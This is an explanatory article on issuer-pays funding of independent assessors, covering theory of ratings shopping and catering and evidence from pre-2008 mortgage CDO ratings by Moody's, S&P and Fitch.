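# Issuer-pays funding and shopping among competing independent assessors

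## How paying and choosing an assessor affects its findings

Many safety and financial rules depend on outside assessors, who examine a firm or its product and report whether it meets a standard. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, certifiers approve medical devices before sale, engineers assess the stability of dams, and garages test car emissions. In many of these fields, the firm being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. People in finance call this "issuer-pays" because the issuer, the company or bank selling a bond, pays for its rating. Auditors usually call it "auditee pays". Companies that build the most capable AI models have also begun to hire outside evaluators, and new laws and voluntary pledges started to expand that market in 2026.

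An assessor may go easy on whoever pays it. Rating agencies have faced this worry since the early 1970s, when they stopped selling ratings to investors and began charging issuers. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) mentions the usual explanation for the switch, that photocopiers let investors copy ratings cheaply, so few needed to buy them. Yet biased ratings became a major public concern only after highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, more than thirty years after the switch. Skreta and Veldkamp treat the delay as a sign that something besides the fee must have changed, and on that point they are surely right.

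### Four questions inside one label

Under issuer-pays funding, the terms of payment matter as much as who pays. A flat fee, due whatever the verdict, gives the firm less leverage than a contingent fee, whose payment or size depends on what the assessor finds. It also matters who chooses the assessor, since whoever does can usually drop it next time, and whether the firm has other assessors to turn to. Another factor is whether anyone repeats the assessor's work, or at least compares its verdicts with what happened later.

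Paying an assessor and choosing it are separate powers, and a firm can have one without the other. A regulator can assign assessors by lot and still bill the firm, which then has little influence over the result. If a public fund pays every assessor the same flat fee but firms still choose their own, the lenient assessors will get more of the work. A firm may also be free to choose on paper but have only one qualified assessor available. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) model part of this distinction. They work out how best to pay a rating agency whose effort nobody can observe, depending on whether a public planner, the firm or the investors order the rating.

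Real reforms tend to change several of these factors at once, as a well-known experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did, so it is hard to tell which change caused the results. Theory is useful here mainly because researchers can vary one factor at a time in a model.

### Shopping

Shopping means seeking opinions from several assessors, or replacing one, in order to use the most favourable opinion. It inflates results even when every assessor is honest.

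Suppose each assessor measures a product's quality with some error. The errors are independent, average zero, and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of opinions land within *s* of the truth. Any single opinion is then right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average because the firm picked it for being high.

| Opinions sought | Average overstatement in the best one | Chance of at least one pass, if each assessor would pass the product 20% of the time |
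|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 36% |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 49% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 67% |

The last column is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of assessors. The two columns describe the same effect. If each assessor would pass a product 20% of the time, its true quality is 0.84*s* below the pass mark. The best of three opinions overstates quality by about that much on average, so the product gets through about half the time. A firm that keeps trying new assessors until one passes the product will need five assessments on average.

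If assessors rely on the same data or method, their errors are correlated, and an issuer gains less by shopping among them. With two assessors, the overstatement in the more favorable opinion is 0.56*s* if their errors are independent and 0.40*s* if the correlation is one half. However, assessors who make the same mistakes also cannot correct one another.

Readers normally see one favourable report and don't know whether it was the first opinion or the best of five. If they knew that a firm had asked three assessors and published one, they could correct for the selection by subtracting 0.85*s*. *What Happens When Ratings Shopping is Visible?* (Kallapur, Khizer and colleagues, 2022) studies India because regulators there require rating agencies to disclose the ratings that issuers turned down. Elsewhere, the extent of shopping is largely guesswork.

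Shopping becomes more profitable as *s* grows, and Skreta and Veldkamp use this to answer the thirty-year puzzle. In their model, an issuer knows what an asset is worth and can privately obtain one or two honest ratings. It then publishes both, one or neither, and auctions the asset. Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one with noisier ratings. Publishing a second rating reduces investors' uncertainty, so risk-averse investors pay more. Hiding the lower rating raises investors' estimate of what the asset is worth. With a simple asset, the two ratings nearly coincide, so there is little to hide. As the noise grows, the ratings spread apart, and at some point hiding the lower one becomes the better strategy. An issuer may then even prefer to design a more complicated asset, since a wider spread of ratings has a higher maximum.

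On this account, the agencies need not have changed their behaviour. The mix of assets they rated shifted towards structured finance, securities made by pooling loans and dividing the payments into slices of different risk. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, the average bias rises with complexity only until the noise in a rating is nearly three times the spread of the asset's payoff. Beyond that, a rating carries so little information that issuers stop buying any. Adding more agencies makes the bias worse or at best leaves it unchanged, for the reason given in the table.

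Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends heavily on the assumption that investors take every published rating as unbiased and read nothing into a missing one. Suspicious investors would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would then publish every rating. The defence is that investors had learned from decades of simple bonds and could not have spotted the change until enough complex assets had paid out or failed. That seems plausible for a sudden shift, but less so for a market where everyone has known about shopping for years. Skreta and Veldkamp also acknowledge that wary investors could make shopping unprofitable after the crisis.

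Forcing firms to disclose every opinion they obtain works in the model, but Skreta and Veldkamp point out two difficulties in practice. There is no clear line between informal advice and a rating, and an issuer who dislikes a proposed rating can alter the asset slightly, so that the old rating no longer applies to anything on sale.

### Catering

Catering occurs when an assessor loosens its standard to win or keep a client. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, stress that catering and shopping overlap, because agencies are under pressure to loosen their standards when issuers can take their business elsewhere. They distinguish the two by comparing securities that have one top rating with those that have two. If agencies hold to their standards and issuers shop, a security with two top ratings has met both agencies' standards and should do better than a security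 with only one. If agencies cater, the second rating is no evidence of quality. Among the pre-crisis securities they examined, those with two top ratings defaulted more often than those with one, which shopping alone cannot explain.

The condition for catering is short. An assessor has reason to inflate when

gain from keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

With a gain of $1 million and a loss of $10 million, the chance of exposure must be above 10% to deter it.

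For many products, an inflated finding is exposed only if the product fails. If a product has a 2% chance of failing while anyone still remembers who approved it, the assessor's loss from exposure has to exceed $50 million to outweigh a $1 million gain from inflating the finding, and a small assessor may not have $50 million to lose. A backcheck, in which someone else repeats the assessor's measurement, can expose inflation without waiting for a failure. If backchecks always caught inflation and being caught cost the assessor $10 million, repeating slightly more than one job in ten would be enough to make inflation unprofitable on average.

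Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive a version of this condition and then examine how competition changes it. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal that is correct with probability *e*, shows the issuer a proposed report, and collects its fee only if the issuer publishes it. No issuer pays for a bad report, so the fee is contingent on a good one. If the agency reports a bad signal as good and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it an amount *R*. The chance of this after an inflated report is *e* × *p*, so the agency inflates whenever its fee exceeds *e* × *p* × *R*. If the signal is correct 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, the chance of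 exposure is 18%, and the agency's reputation must be worth at least $5.6 million to deter it from inflating a report for a $1 million fee.

In the model, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take a good report at face value and buy more than they should. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good report is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. For this reason, Bolton and colleagues expect ratings inflation to be worst in booms, when investors check less and defaults are too rare to expose it.

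Adding a second agency can mislead trusting investors even when both agencies are honest. If the two disagree, the issuer publishes the good report and drops the bad one, and these investors overbuy. With a single honest agency, the most an issuer can do with a bad report is stay silent. Two opinions would be better than one if investors saw both, but Bolton and colleagues prove that an honest monopoly leaves the market as a whole better off than an honest duopoly, because the issuer uses the extra information selectively or wastes it. Competition doesn't help either when agencies inflate their reports whether there is one agency or two.

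Competition can improve results in one exceptional case, where two competing agencies would report honestly but a single agency would inflate. A second good report is worth less to the issuer than the first, so each agency gains less by lying. But each also has less future profit to lose, which weakens its reason to be honest. The exception requires a small share of trusting investors and a second opinion that adds little to the first, so it is a weak basis for recommending competition.

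Another result in the same paper is probably more useful. If a rule made issuers buy a rating from both agencies, the agencies would report truthfully because their sales would no longer depend on what they reported, and investors would see all the available information. Issuers would still pay both agencies, but they could no longer choose which ratings to buy.

The model's assumptions may limit how far its results apply elsewhere. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they call somewhat extreme, and for most of the paper they treat the value of a reputation as given. They allow only two agencies and two grades. The result on competition also requires a minimum share of trusting buyers; if all buyers were sophisticated, no issuer would shop for ratings. The assumption that some buyers are trusting may be safer outside finance,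 since a patient with an implant or a family living below a dam has little option but to trust the certificate, while a hedge fund can hire its own analysts.

Evidence from government debt ratings on the effects of competition is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports signs that DBRS, a smaller agency, rated rather leniently to gain market share, and that stronger regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for this purpose. That fits the catering condition, in which competition raises the gain from leniency and supervision raises the chance of being penalized for it.

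### How far reputation helps

Rating agencies usually reply that their opinions are worth buying only because investors believe them, so they would be foolish to risk that belief for one client's fee. The argument has force. The agencies are claiming that the loss on the right-hand side of the condition above is so large that even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter them.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model whether an agency's concern for its reputation keeps its ratings honest. They find that it does only while a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings with certainty. Inflated ratings sell because the agency has a good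 name, so the agency with the best name has the most to gain from inflating. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which the agency earns trust with accurate ratings and later exploits it.

A rough calculation shows why an assessor's mix of income matters. If an assessor earns $1 million a year from a client who wants a lenient verdict and $9 million from unrelated work that it would lose if exposed, an 11% chance of exposure is about enough to keep it honest. If each source brings in $5 million, exposure has to be certain. If the client pays $6 million and the other work brings in $4 million, even certain exposure would not deter it. This calculation overstates the case somewhat because it counts a single year and leaves out later fees from the client. The main question about any assessor is therefore how much of its income would remain if it lost the clients it is most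 tempted to please.

Mathis and colleagues support their prediction with evidence that the share of subprime mortgage securities receiving the top rating rose over the eight years before they wrote. This trend is consistent with their model, but an honest mistake common to all the agencies would also produce it. The model has only one agency, so it doesn't cover shopping or competition. A "complex" product in the model is just one where the agency's reputation is at stake.

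Bolton and colleagues also built a two-period version of their model in which reputation arises within the model. The agency always inflates in the last period because it has no future profits to protect. Honesty in the first period preserves its chance to inflate later, but the agency stays honest only if future profits outweigh present ones by a factor of more than 1/(*e* × *p*), or about 5.6 with the numbers used earlier. This threshold is the same for one agency or two.

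### The case for letting the issuer pay

The best argument for issuer-pays is that the results are free to the public. An issuer that has paid for a rating wants everyone to see it, so small investors, journalists and regulators get the same information as the largest fund.

Skreta and Veldkamp examine a problem with making investors pay for ratings, which are costly to produce but nearly free to copy. Suppose a rating costs $200,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each investor. A hundred buyers could share the cost at $2,000 each and all benefit. But the first buyer, alone, would face the full $200,000, so it is quite possible that nobody buys because nobody else is buying. Investors can also free-ride without seeing a copy of the rating, by watching the price that better-informed investors are willing to pay. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that switching to investor-paid ratings would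 cure the bias but might destroy the market, and that biased ratings could be better than none.

Bolton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a market with inflating agencies is worse off than one with no agencies. The two results are compatible because they involve different problems. A shopped rating still carries information because it is the more favourable of two honest measurements, whereas an inflating agency in the Bolton model calls everything good, so its report carries none. The defence of issuer-pays is therefore much stronger where the problem is shopping than where it is catering.

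The other traditional argument for having the assessed firm pay is access. The firm holds loan files, test results and design documents that no outsider can get, and it will share them more readily with an assessor it has hired and bound to confidentiality. But the firm also chooses what to share. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2024), in *Credit Ratings*, model an issuer that can manipulate what the agency sees, and show that stricter screening sometimes leads the issuer to manipulate more.

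Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* that investors who pay for a rating want it to help them trade, so the agency bases it entirely on the firm's underlying condition. A firm's insiders will pay for a rating that also reflects their own effort, because the rating affects the price at which they may later sell. This gives them a reason to work harder, which they would lose if agencies were forced to charge investors instead. The argument is about what an agency chooses to measure and does not address whether the agency biases the result. Even in their model, the threat of a new competitor is enough to distort the rating and reduce effort.

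Other payers also have their own interests. Some funds are allowed to hold only assets above a certain rating, and Skreta and Veldkamp show that these investors gain from inflated ratings, which let them buy more kinds of assets. The effect on prices is limited because they still bid according to what they actually know. Mathis and colleagues propose that a trading platform pay instead. How well that works must depend on how the platform earns its money. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model online marketplaces that rate their own sellers, and find that a marketplace funded by sales commissions has an incentive to inflate those ratings.

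Opinion remains divided on whether issuers should pay for ratings. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the present system because it is transparent and because agencies have reputations to protect. Pagano and Volpin (2009), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, propose making investors pay and publishing the data on the underlying loans, which would also weaken the argument from access. Skreta and Veldkamp think free-riding may be manageable for complex securities, because most buyers are institutions large enough to want a rating whether or not anyone else pays for it.

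Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, faults critics of issuer pay for assuming that an agency with no reason to inflate ratings will have a reason to make them accurate. Bolton and colleagues face the same problem with their preferred remedy, a fee that the issuer pays in advance whatever the rating. The fee stops the agency from selling good reports. But if careful work is expensive and nobody can observe it, an agency that has already been paid will do as little as possible, and its ratings will be no better than chance. Issuers would foresee this and not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore combine the advance fee with compulsory disclosure of every rating, to stop shopping, and with a supervisor who examines the agency's methods.

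## Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

The American market for mortgage securities had none of these three safeguards before the crisis. An issuer usually paid an agency only if it used the agency's rating, and it could keep an unfavorable rating private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, got limited powers over the agencies only in 2007, under a law that barred it from regulating their methods. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issued nearly all the ratings. In 2007 and 2008 they downgraded tens of thousands of securities, many of which they had recently rated AAA, the highest grade.

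Surviving records show both what the agencies' models calculated and the ratings the agencies gave. Researchers have used these records to look for shopping and catering, and to test the agencies' own explanation that they misjudged the housing market along with everyone else.

### How mortgages became AAA securities

In structured finance, a bank divides the claim on a pool of mortgages into ranked tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the next one only when the lowest is exhausted, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Under the simplest arrangement, by contrast, every investor gets a proportional share of the borrowers' payments and bears the same risk.

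The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, traced one such deal from 2006. Citigroup bought subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from the lender New Century and turned them into securities worth about $946 million.

| S&P rating | Amount ($ million) | Share of the deal | Interest above the benchmark rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 737.0 | 78% | 0.04 to 0.24 |
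| AA+ to AA− | 97.5 | 10% | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| A+ to A− | 43.6 | 5% | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 30.2 | 3% | 0.70 to 1.50 |
| BB+ and BB | 24.6 | 3% | 2.50 |
| Unrated | 13.3 | 1% | none stated |

The tranches below AAA make up 22% of the deal. If the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan, borrowers owing 44% of the pool would have to default before AAA investors lost any principal, so there was at least a case for rating that part of the deal AAA.

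The BBB tranches were much more fragile. On these figures, they would lose nothing until the pool lost 4% and be worthless once it lost 7.2%, ignoring the interest payments that also absorb some losses. Banks sold most such tranches to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled tranches from many deals and issued new tranches against the pool. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) note in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that 70% to 85% of a structured deal typically came out as AAA, whatever the pool contained. A CDO that held little except BBB tranches could therefore be mostly AAA itself.

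The CDO's AAA rating was based on the assumption that some of its BBB tranches would fail while others survived. But those tranches would all fail over the same narrow range of losses. If mortgage pools across the country lost 7% at about the same time, nearly everything in the CDO would be worthless, and its AAA tranche would fail too. The rating therefore depended almost entirely on how likely mortgages in different places were to default together.

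### Why buyers wanted the label

Many buyers needed securities to be highly rated, apart from any information the ratings provided. Under US rules, banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much against one rated BB. Money market funds could buy only highly rated securities, and pension funds needed a rating of at least A. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agencies had received "a blank check".

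Structured finance also let these buyers get around their own restrictions. Benmelech and Dlugosz explain that an investor who could not hold risky company loans could hold a AAA security made from them, and earn more interest than on a corporate bond with the same rating. Such a buyer has little reason to punish an agency for generous ratings. Investors also could not easily punish agencies in court, because judges treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment.

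The rules don't explain why so much of each deal had to be AAA, since many of them treated AA just as favorably. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that investors may have sorted securities into riskless and risky, and counted only AAA as riskless. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that 84% of rated CDO debt by value was AAA, compared with 12% of corporate debt issued over the same period.

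### How issuers came to pay

Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge issuers. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the agencies had lost standing after the crash of 1929 because they had largely failed to foresee it, and their business stagnated for decades.

The usual explanation for the switch to issuer-pays funding is photocopying. Another is that the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made lenders nervous, which may have made other companies willing to pay for a good rating. A third, which fits the dates rather badly, is that regulation had made ratings indispensable to issuers, so agencies could charge them. Rules on banks' bond holdings had relied on ratings since the 1930s, yet investors kept paying for ratings for another forty years. The rule that the Financial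 Crisis Inquiry Commission treats as the watershed, which tied securities brokers' capital requirements to ratings, came in 1975, after the switch, though it probably helps explain why the new arrangement lasted.

Issuer-pays funding alone was not enough to cause the later collapse in mortgage security ratings, because issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, which did not collapse. Using Moody's records, Benmelech and Dlugosz show that in 2002, a bad year for companies, Moody's downgraded 30% of the corporate bonds it rated, but by an average of only 1.8 notches, or steps on the rating scale. Its downgrades of structured securities in 2008 averaged 5.6 notches.

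### How a bank bought a rating

The agencies gave their rating software to the people who designed CDOs, so a bank often knew roughly what rating a deal would get before it approached an agency. According to Griffin and Tang, the bank then sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to the analysts for a preliminary view. If the agency took the deal, its analysts and the bank's staff discussed the assumptions, sometimes through several versions. The pool was often still incomplete, so the analysts worked from a projection of its contents.

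CDO prospectuses typically named the ratings required before the sale could go ahead. A bank unhappy with an agency's view could change the tranches, try to persuade the analyst or turn to another agency. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes the SEC's finding that an agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a breakup fee for its work. Moody's could earn up to half a million dollars from a standard CDO, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. An analyst who held out for a stricter rating therefore risked losing the agency most of that fee.

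The agencies did not discuss deals with one another, but a banker could selectively tell one agency about another's preliminary view. Griffin and colleagues cite Kolchinsky's testimony that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while he ran the Moody's group that rated these CDOs. The banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

A refusal could also endanger later business. A handful of banks arranged a large share of CDOs and regularly brought new ones to be rated, whereas no single one of the thousands of companies that issue corporate bonds matters much to an agency. Structured finance brought in close to half of Moody's rating revenue in the boom years. Many of its analysts also left to work for banks, so those who stayed often negotiated with former colleagues.

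### The collapse and the official inquiries

In the summer of 2006, Goldman Sachs put together a pool of $338 million of second mortgages to subprime borrowers. Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice, worth $165 million, AAA on 17 August 2006. Moody's cut that slice to the lowest investment grade on 16 August 2007 and to junk that December (New York Times, 2008).

The same thing happened across the market. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 986 downgrades of structured securities by Moody's in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first three quarters of 2008. Nearly a third of the 2008 downgrades were of AAA securities. By early 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written off $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities (hereafter "mortgage CDOs").

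Moody's downgraded about 26% of structured securities in 2008, measured against the 111,988 rated securities that Benmelech and Dlugosz give for January of that year. Elsewhere they put the share at 6.7%, which seems to be a mistake. That figure is based on 442,908 rated securities, more than twice the 179,760 in their whole database.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the mass downgrades, which began in July 2007, perhaps did more than any other single event to set off the crisis. It blamed the inaccurate ratings on the agencies' drive for market share and on pressure from investment banks, but also on poor models and too few staff. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly found that agencies felt pressure to give favourable ratings because issuers could choose which agency to use.

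Some of the agencies' own staff had worried about this. An analyst at one agency complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In October 2007, Moody's chief risk officer warned the chief executive that bankers continually "pitched" its employees and that this could colour their judgement, according to an email quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. At S&P, a 2004 memorandum gave client-relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria, according to Efing and Hau, who cite the US Justice Department's lawsuit against the company.

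Messages like these show that staff felt the pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it changed a rating. The SEC went through more than two million emails and found few as damning. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the company compromised its standards to please issuers. Researchers had to compare the actual ratings to learn how widespread the problem was.

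### One rating or two

If issuers shopped for ratings, signs of it should appear in securities with a single rating, since the issuer may have hidden a second opinion. Benmelech and Dlugosz compared the ratings at issue and in January 2008 of 30,499 securities that served as collateral for 534 mortgage CDOs. After adjusting for year of issue and type of security, they found that securities with one rating were 6 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded than those with three. The gap was nearly 14 points among AAA securities, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant in a different version of the analysis. Securities rated only by S&P did worst.

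That is consistent with ratings shopping, and the S&P result has a plausible explanation. When S&P rated CDOs made from corporate debt, its model assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated, which allowed larger AAA tranches. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals under review, and no other agency had rated 14 of those deals.

However, more than 80% of the securities in the sample had two or three ratings. Those with one accounted for only 238 of 4,938 downgrades, or less than 5%. If shopping caused the whole 6-point gap, it was responsible for roughly 110 downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping led to the collapse. They add that a second rating does not rule out shopping, because an issuer can threaten to drop an agency and then keep it once it gives way. Giving way, however, is a form of catering by the agency.

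Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs' own tranches rather than the collateral inside them. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they found that tranches with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one. They tracked "events of default", which are formal notices that a deal has breached its terms. The odds of such an event were about a third as high for CDOs rated by only Moody's or only S&P as for CDOs rated by both.

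Investors had expected the opposite. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest when only one of the two agencies had rated a CDO, presumably because they suspected that the other had refused. Even 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, three times the usual fee for a rating. Issuers therefore had good reason to buy a second AAA rating even if it gave investors no information.

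These two results appear to contradict each other, since a lone rating is a bad sign in the first and a good one in the second. Part of the explanation is that the studies examined different securities. A mortgage bond inside a CDO and a tranche issued by that CDO are separate products, rated by different methods. The kind of CDO does not explain the difference, because Griffin and colleagues found the same result when they repeated their analysis using only CDOs backed by asset-backed securities. The periods also differ, since Benmelech and Dlugosz had to stop in January 2008, before most of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010.

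The raw numbers also conflict less than the conclusions. Before any adjustment, agencies had downgraded 13% of Benmelech and Dlugosz's securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Single-rated securities do worse only after adjustment for age and type, so that result depends on how well those controls capture a deal's risk. The same caution applies to Griffin and colleagues, who had few single-rated CDOs, about 11% of the total. Issuers may also have sought two ratings for their weaker deals, or aimed those deals at less sophisticated buyers.

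Both results may well be right. An issuer of ordinary mortgage bonds could sometimes do without a second agency, so a strict one lost the job. Buyers of CDOs expected two top ratings, so a bank needed both agencies to agree, and the stricter one came under pressure to be more lenient.

### Ratings above the model

Comparing an agency's ratings with its own calculations is a more direct test of catering. For each CDO, the agency's model produced a loss rate that the pool should exceed no more often than a AAA bond defaults. If that rate was 30%, the other 70% of the deal could be AAA. Griffin and Tang obtained these figures from one of the three agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with the size of the AAA tranches that investors bought.

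On average, the share of a deal rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and it was larger in 84% of cases. The gap was widest where the model was least favourable, which made very different pools look alike. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model supported 43% AAA and the agency granted 69%. In the top fifth, the model supported 85% and the agency added almost nothing.

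Griffin and Tang found that the additions were not explained by features of a deal that a model might leave out, such as insurance, an experienced manager or payment terms that protect the senior investors. CDOs with large additions also suffered worse downgrades than the rest, though they should have performed at least as well if the rating committee had been using good private information.

The agency also applied its own default standard loosely. Before April 2007, just 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its published limit on default risk for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. This had less effect, adding about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches sold as AAA would on average have been rated BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its default standard.

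None of this shows that competition was the reason for the additions, so Griffin and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's calculations for the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults were correlated differed by 57%. Yet when one agency gave AAA to a tranche that both had rated, the other nearly always did too.

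Moody's and S&P reached agreement largely by departing from their own models. If Moody's model supported a AAA share of 80% and S&P's supported 70%, S&P would go about 7 points above its own result, according to the paper's estimates. If the positions were reversed, Moody's would go about 3.5 points above its own. Here too, larger adjustments predicted worse downgrades.

S&P's ratings also tended to fall below those implied by its own model when Moody's was the stricter of the two. This does not quite fit catering, because an agency trying to please clients would have no reason to do it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed their tranches to fit Moody's model, which was slightly more lenient on average, so S&P had no larger tranche to approve. They cannot rule out that S&P was responding to information outside its model, but the link with later downgrades makes catering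 the more convincing explanation.

### Better ratings for bigger clients

If agencies cater to issuers, they should give the most generous ratings to the clients whose business matters most to them. Efing and Hau tested this with 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's rating into the interest margin that investors typically demanded for that grade, and averaged the margins across the deal. They measured an issuer's importance to an agency by how much structured debt it gave the agency to rate in the surrounding twelve months.

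Efing and Hau compared the ratings that the same issuer received from different agencies, because big issuers might deserve better ratings for choosing better loans. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. They also controlled for late payments on the loans and for protections such as insurance and cash reserves. When an issuer's business with an agency was larger by one standard deviation, the margin implied by the rating was 41% lower, or 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.10 for an average deal. The favours were larger for deals with many tranches and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

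The effect is small in absolute terms, and it measures only how much better some clients did than others, so this method would not detect inflation that an agency applied equally to every rating. It is also unclear what caused the effect, because a bank might send more work to an agency whose honest method happens to suit its loans. Of the 672 deals, 620 were European, so the study is better evidence of how the agencies treated valued clients than of what went wrong with American subprime mortgages.

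### How much honest error explains

In their defence, the agencies say they misjudged the housing market. Deven Sharma, then S&P's president, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening.

The models contained large errors. Moody's simulations of mortgage pools assumed on average that house prices would keep rising, and gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall. The company had no model designed for subprime loans until late 2006, after the market had peaked. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, its analysts rated CDOs by starting from Moody's existing ratings of the mortgage securities and never examined the underlying loans, so any error in those ratings carried over into the CDO ratings. The analysts also had almost no data on how often mortgage securities defaulted together. Gary Witt, a former manager in the CDO unit, said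 of the correlation estimates that Moody's "made them up" after asking its analysts for their impressions.

A small mistake about correlation has a large effect. For a pool of *n* loans, each with default probability *p*, and with correlation *ρ* between the defaults of any two, the variance of the pool's default rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the pool grows, but the second does not. In a pool of 1,000 loans that each have a 5% chance of default, the standard deviation of the default rate is 0.7 percentage points if defaults are independent, and a rate of 10% is practically impossible. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is 4.9 points, and a rate of 10% is not unusual. Adding more loans from the same housing market barely reduces this risk. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that residential mortgage securities made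 up about 70% of the assets in the average mortgage CDO, and that most of the rest were other CDOs exposed to housing.

The pattern of failures also suggests error. By July 2009, the agencies had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs in Griffin and Tang's sample, but only 30% of those backed by company loans, though they were still reviewing some of the latter. The payment arrangements were the same for both. The banks that arranged the deals also lost heavily. Citigroup wrote off $34 billion on mortgage CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. The banks probably would not have kept so many of these securities if they had known the ratings were worthless, although the bankers who earned bonuses on each deal may have cared less than their shareholders did.

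Ordinary error does not explain everything, however. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one agency that used the same model. One assigned the initial ratings and dealt with the banks, while the other monitored the CDOs afterwards. Across 355 CDOs for which the monitoring department had reported within six months, its estimates of correlation were 15% higher on average. It judged the assets to be at least one notch worse in 37% of cases and better in only 10%. The gap existed before the mortgage market turned in 2007, and it persisted in CDOs whose pools were already complete when the agency first rated them.

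The monitoring department's assumptions also predicted later downgrades better. By its figures, a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA, yet the agency did not change those ratings. An honest mistake would have affected both departments equally, so the gap between them is a fair measure of bias. That gap is small compared with the whole failure. The monitors' assumptions made the pools look about 5% riskier, whereas Moody's doubled or tripled the correlation it assumed when it replaced its CDO assumptions in late 2008. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the monitors evidently shared most of the error.

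Without the additions to the models, the average AAA share in Griffin and Tang's first sample would have been about 63% instead of 75%. Investors at the edge of the AAA tranche would have been better protected, and some would have escaped loss. But a thicker cushion of BBB mortgage tranches gives little protection if those tranches all fail together. Most of the losses on mortgage CDOs therefore probably came from misjudging house prices and correlation. Catering made those losses worse, and it may matter relatively more for CDOs backed by company loans, where the models did less badly. Shopping in the narrow sense, where a dissenting opinion is hidden from investors, can account for only a few percent of the downgrades in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data.

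This division gives the incentives too little weight, because they also affected which errors the agencies corrected. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that issuers will seek out an agency whose model is known to be lenient, and that competition may push every agency towards a model that produces high ratings cheaply. One warning came in 2002 and 2003, when the agencies had to downgrade many CDOs made from risky corporate bonds. Investors then largely abandoned that product, but the agencies moved on to rating mortgage CDOs, and their business grew. Another warning came in 2005, when analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called S&P's assumption about unrelated industries "outdated and implausible".

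No study has measured how much better the models would have been if the agencies had had more reason to improve them. At Moody's, Witt developed a method that accounted for correlation directly, but the company did not apply it to CDOs for another year. He also got permission to examine the mortgage securities inside a few CDOs to check whether Moody's assumptions about correlation were consistent across the two products. A contractual disagreement kept him from buying the software for the analysis, and he never did it.

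## Changes to credit rating rules after 2008

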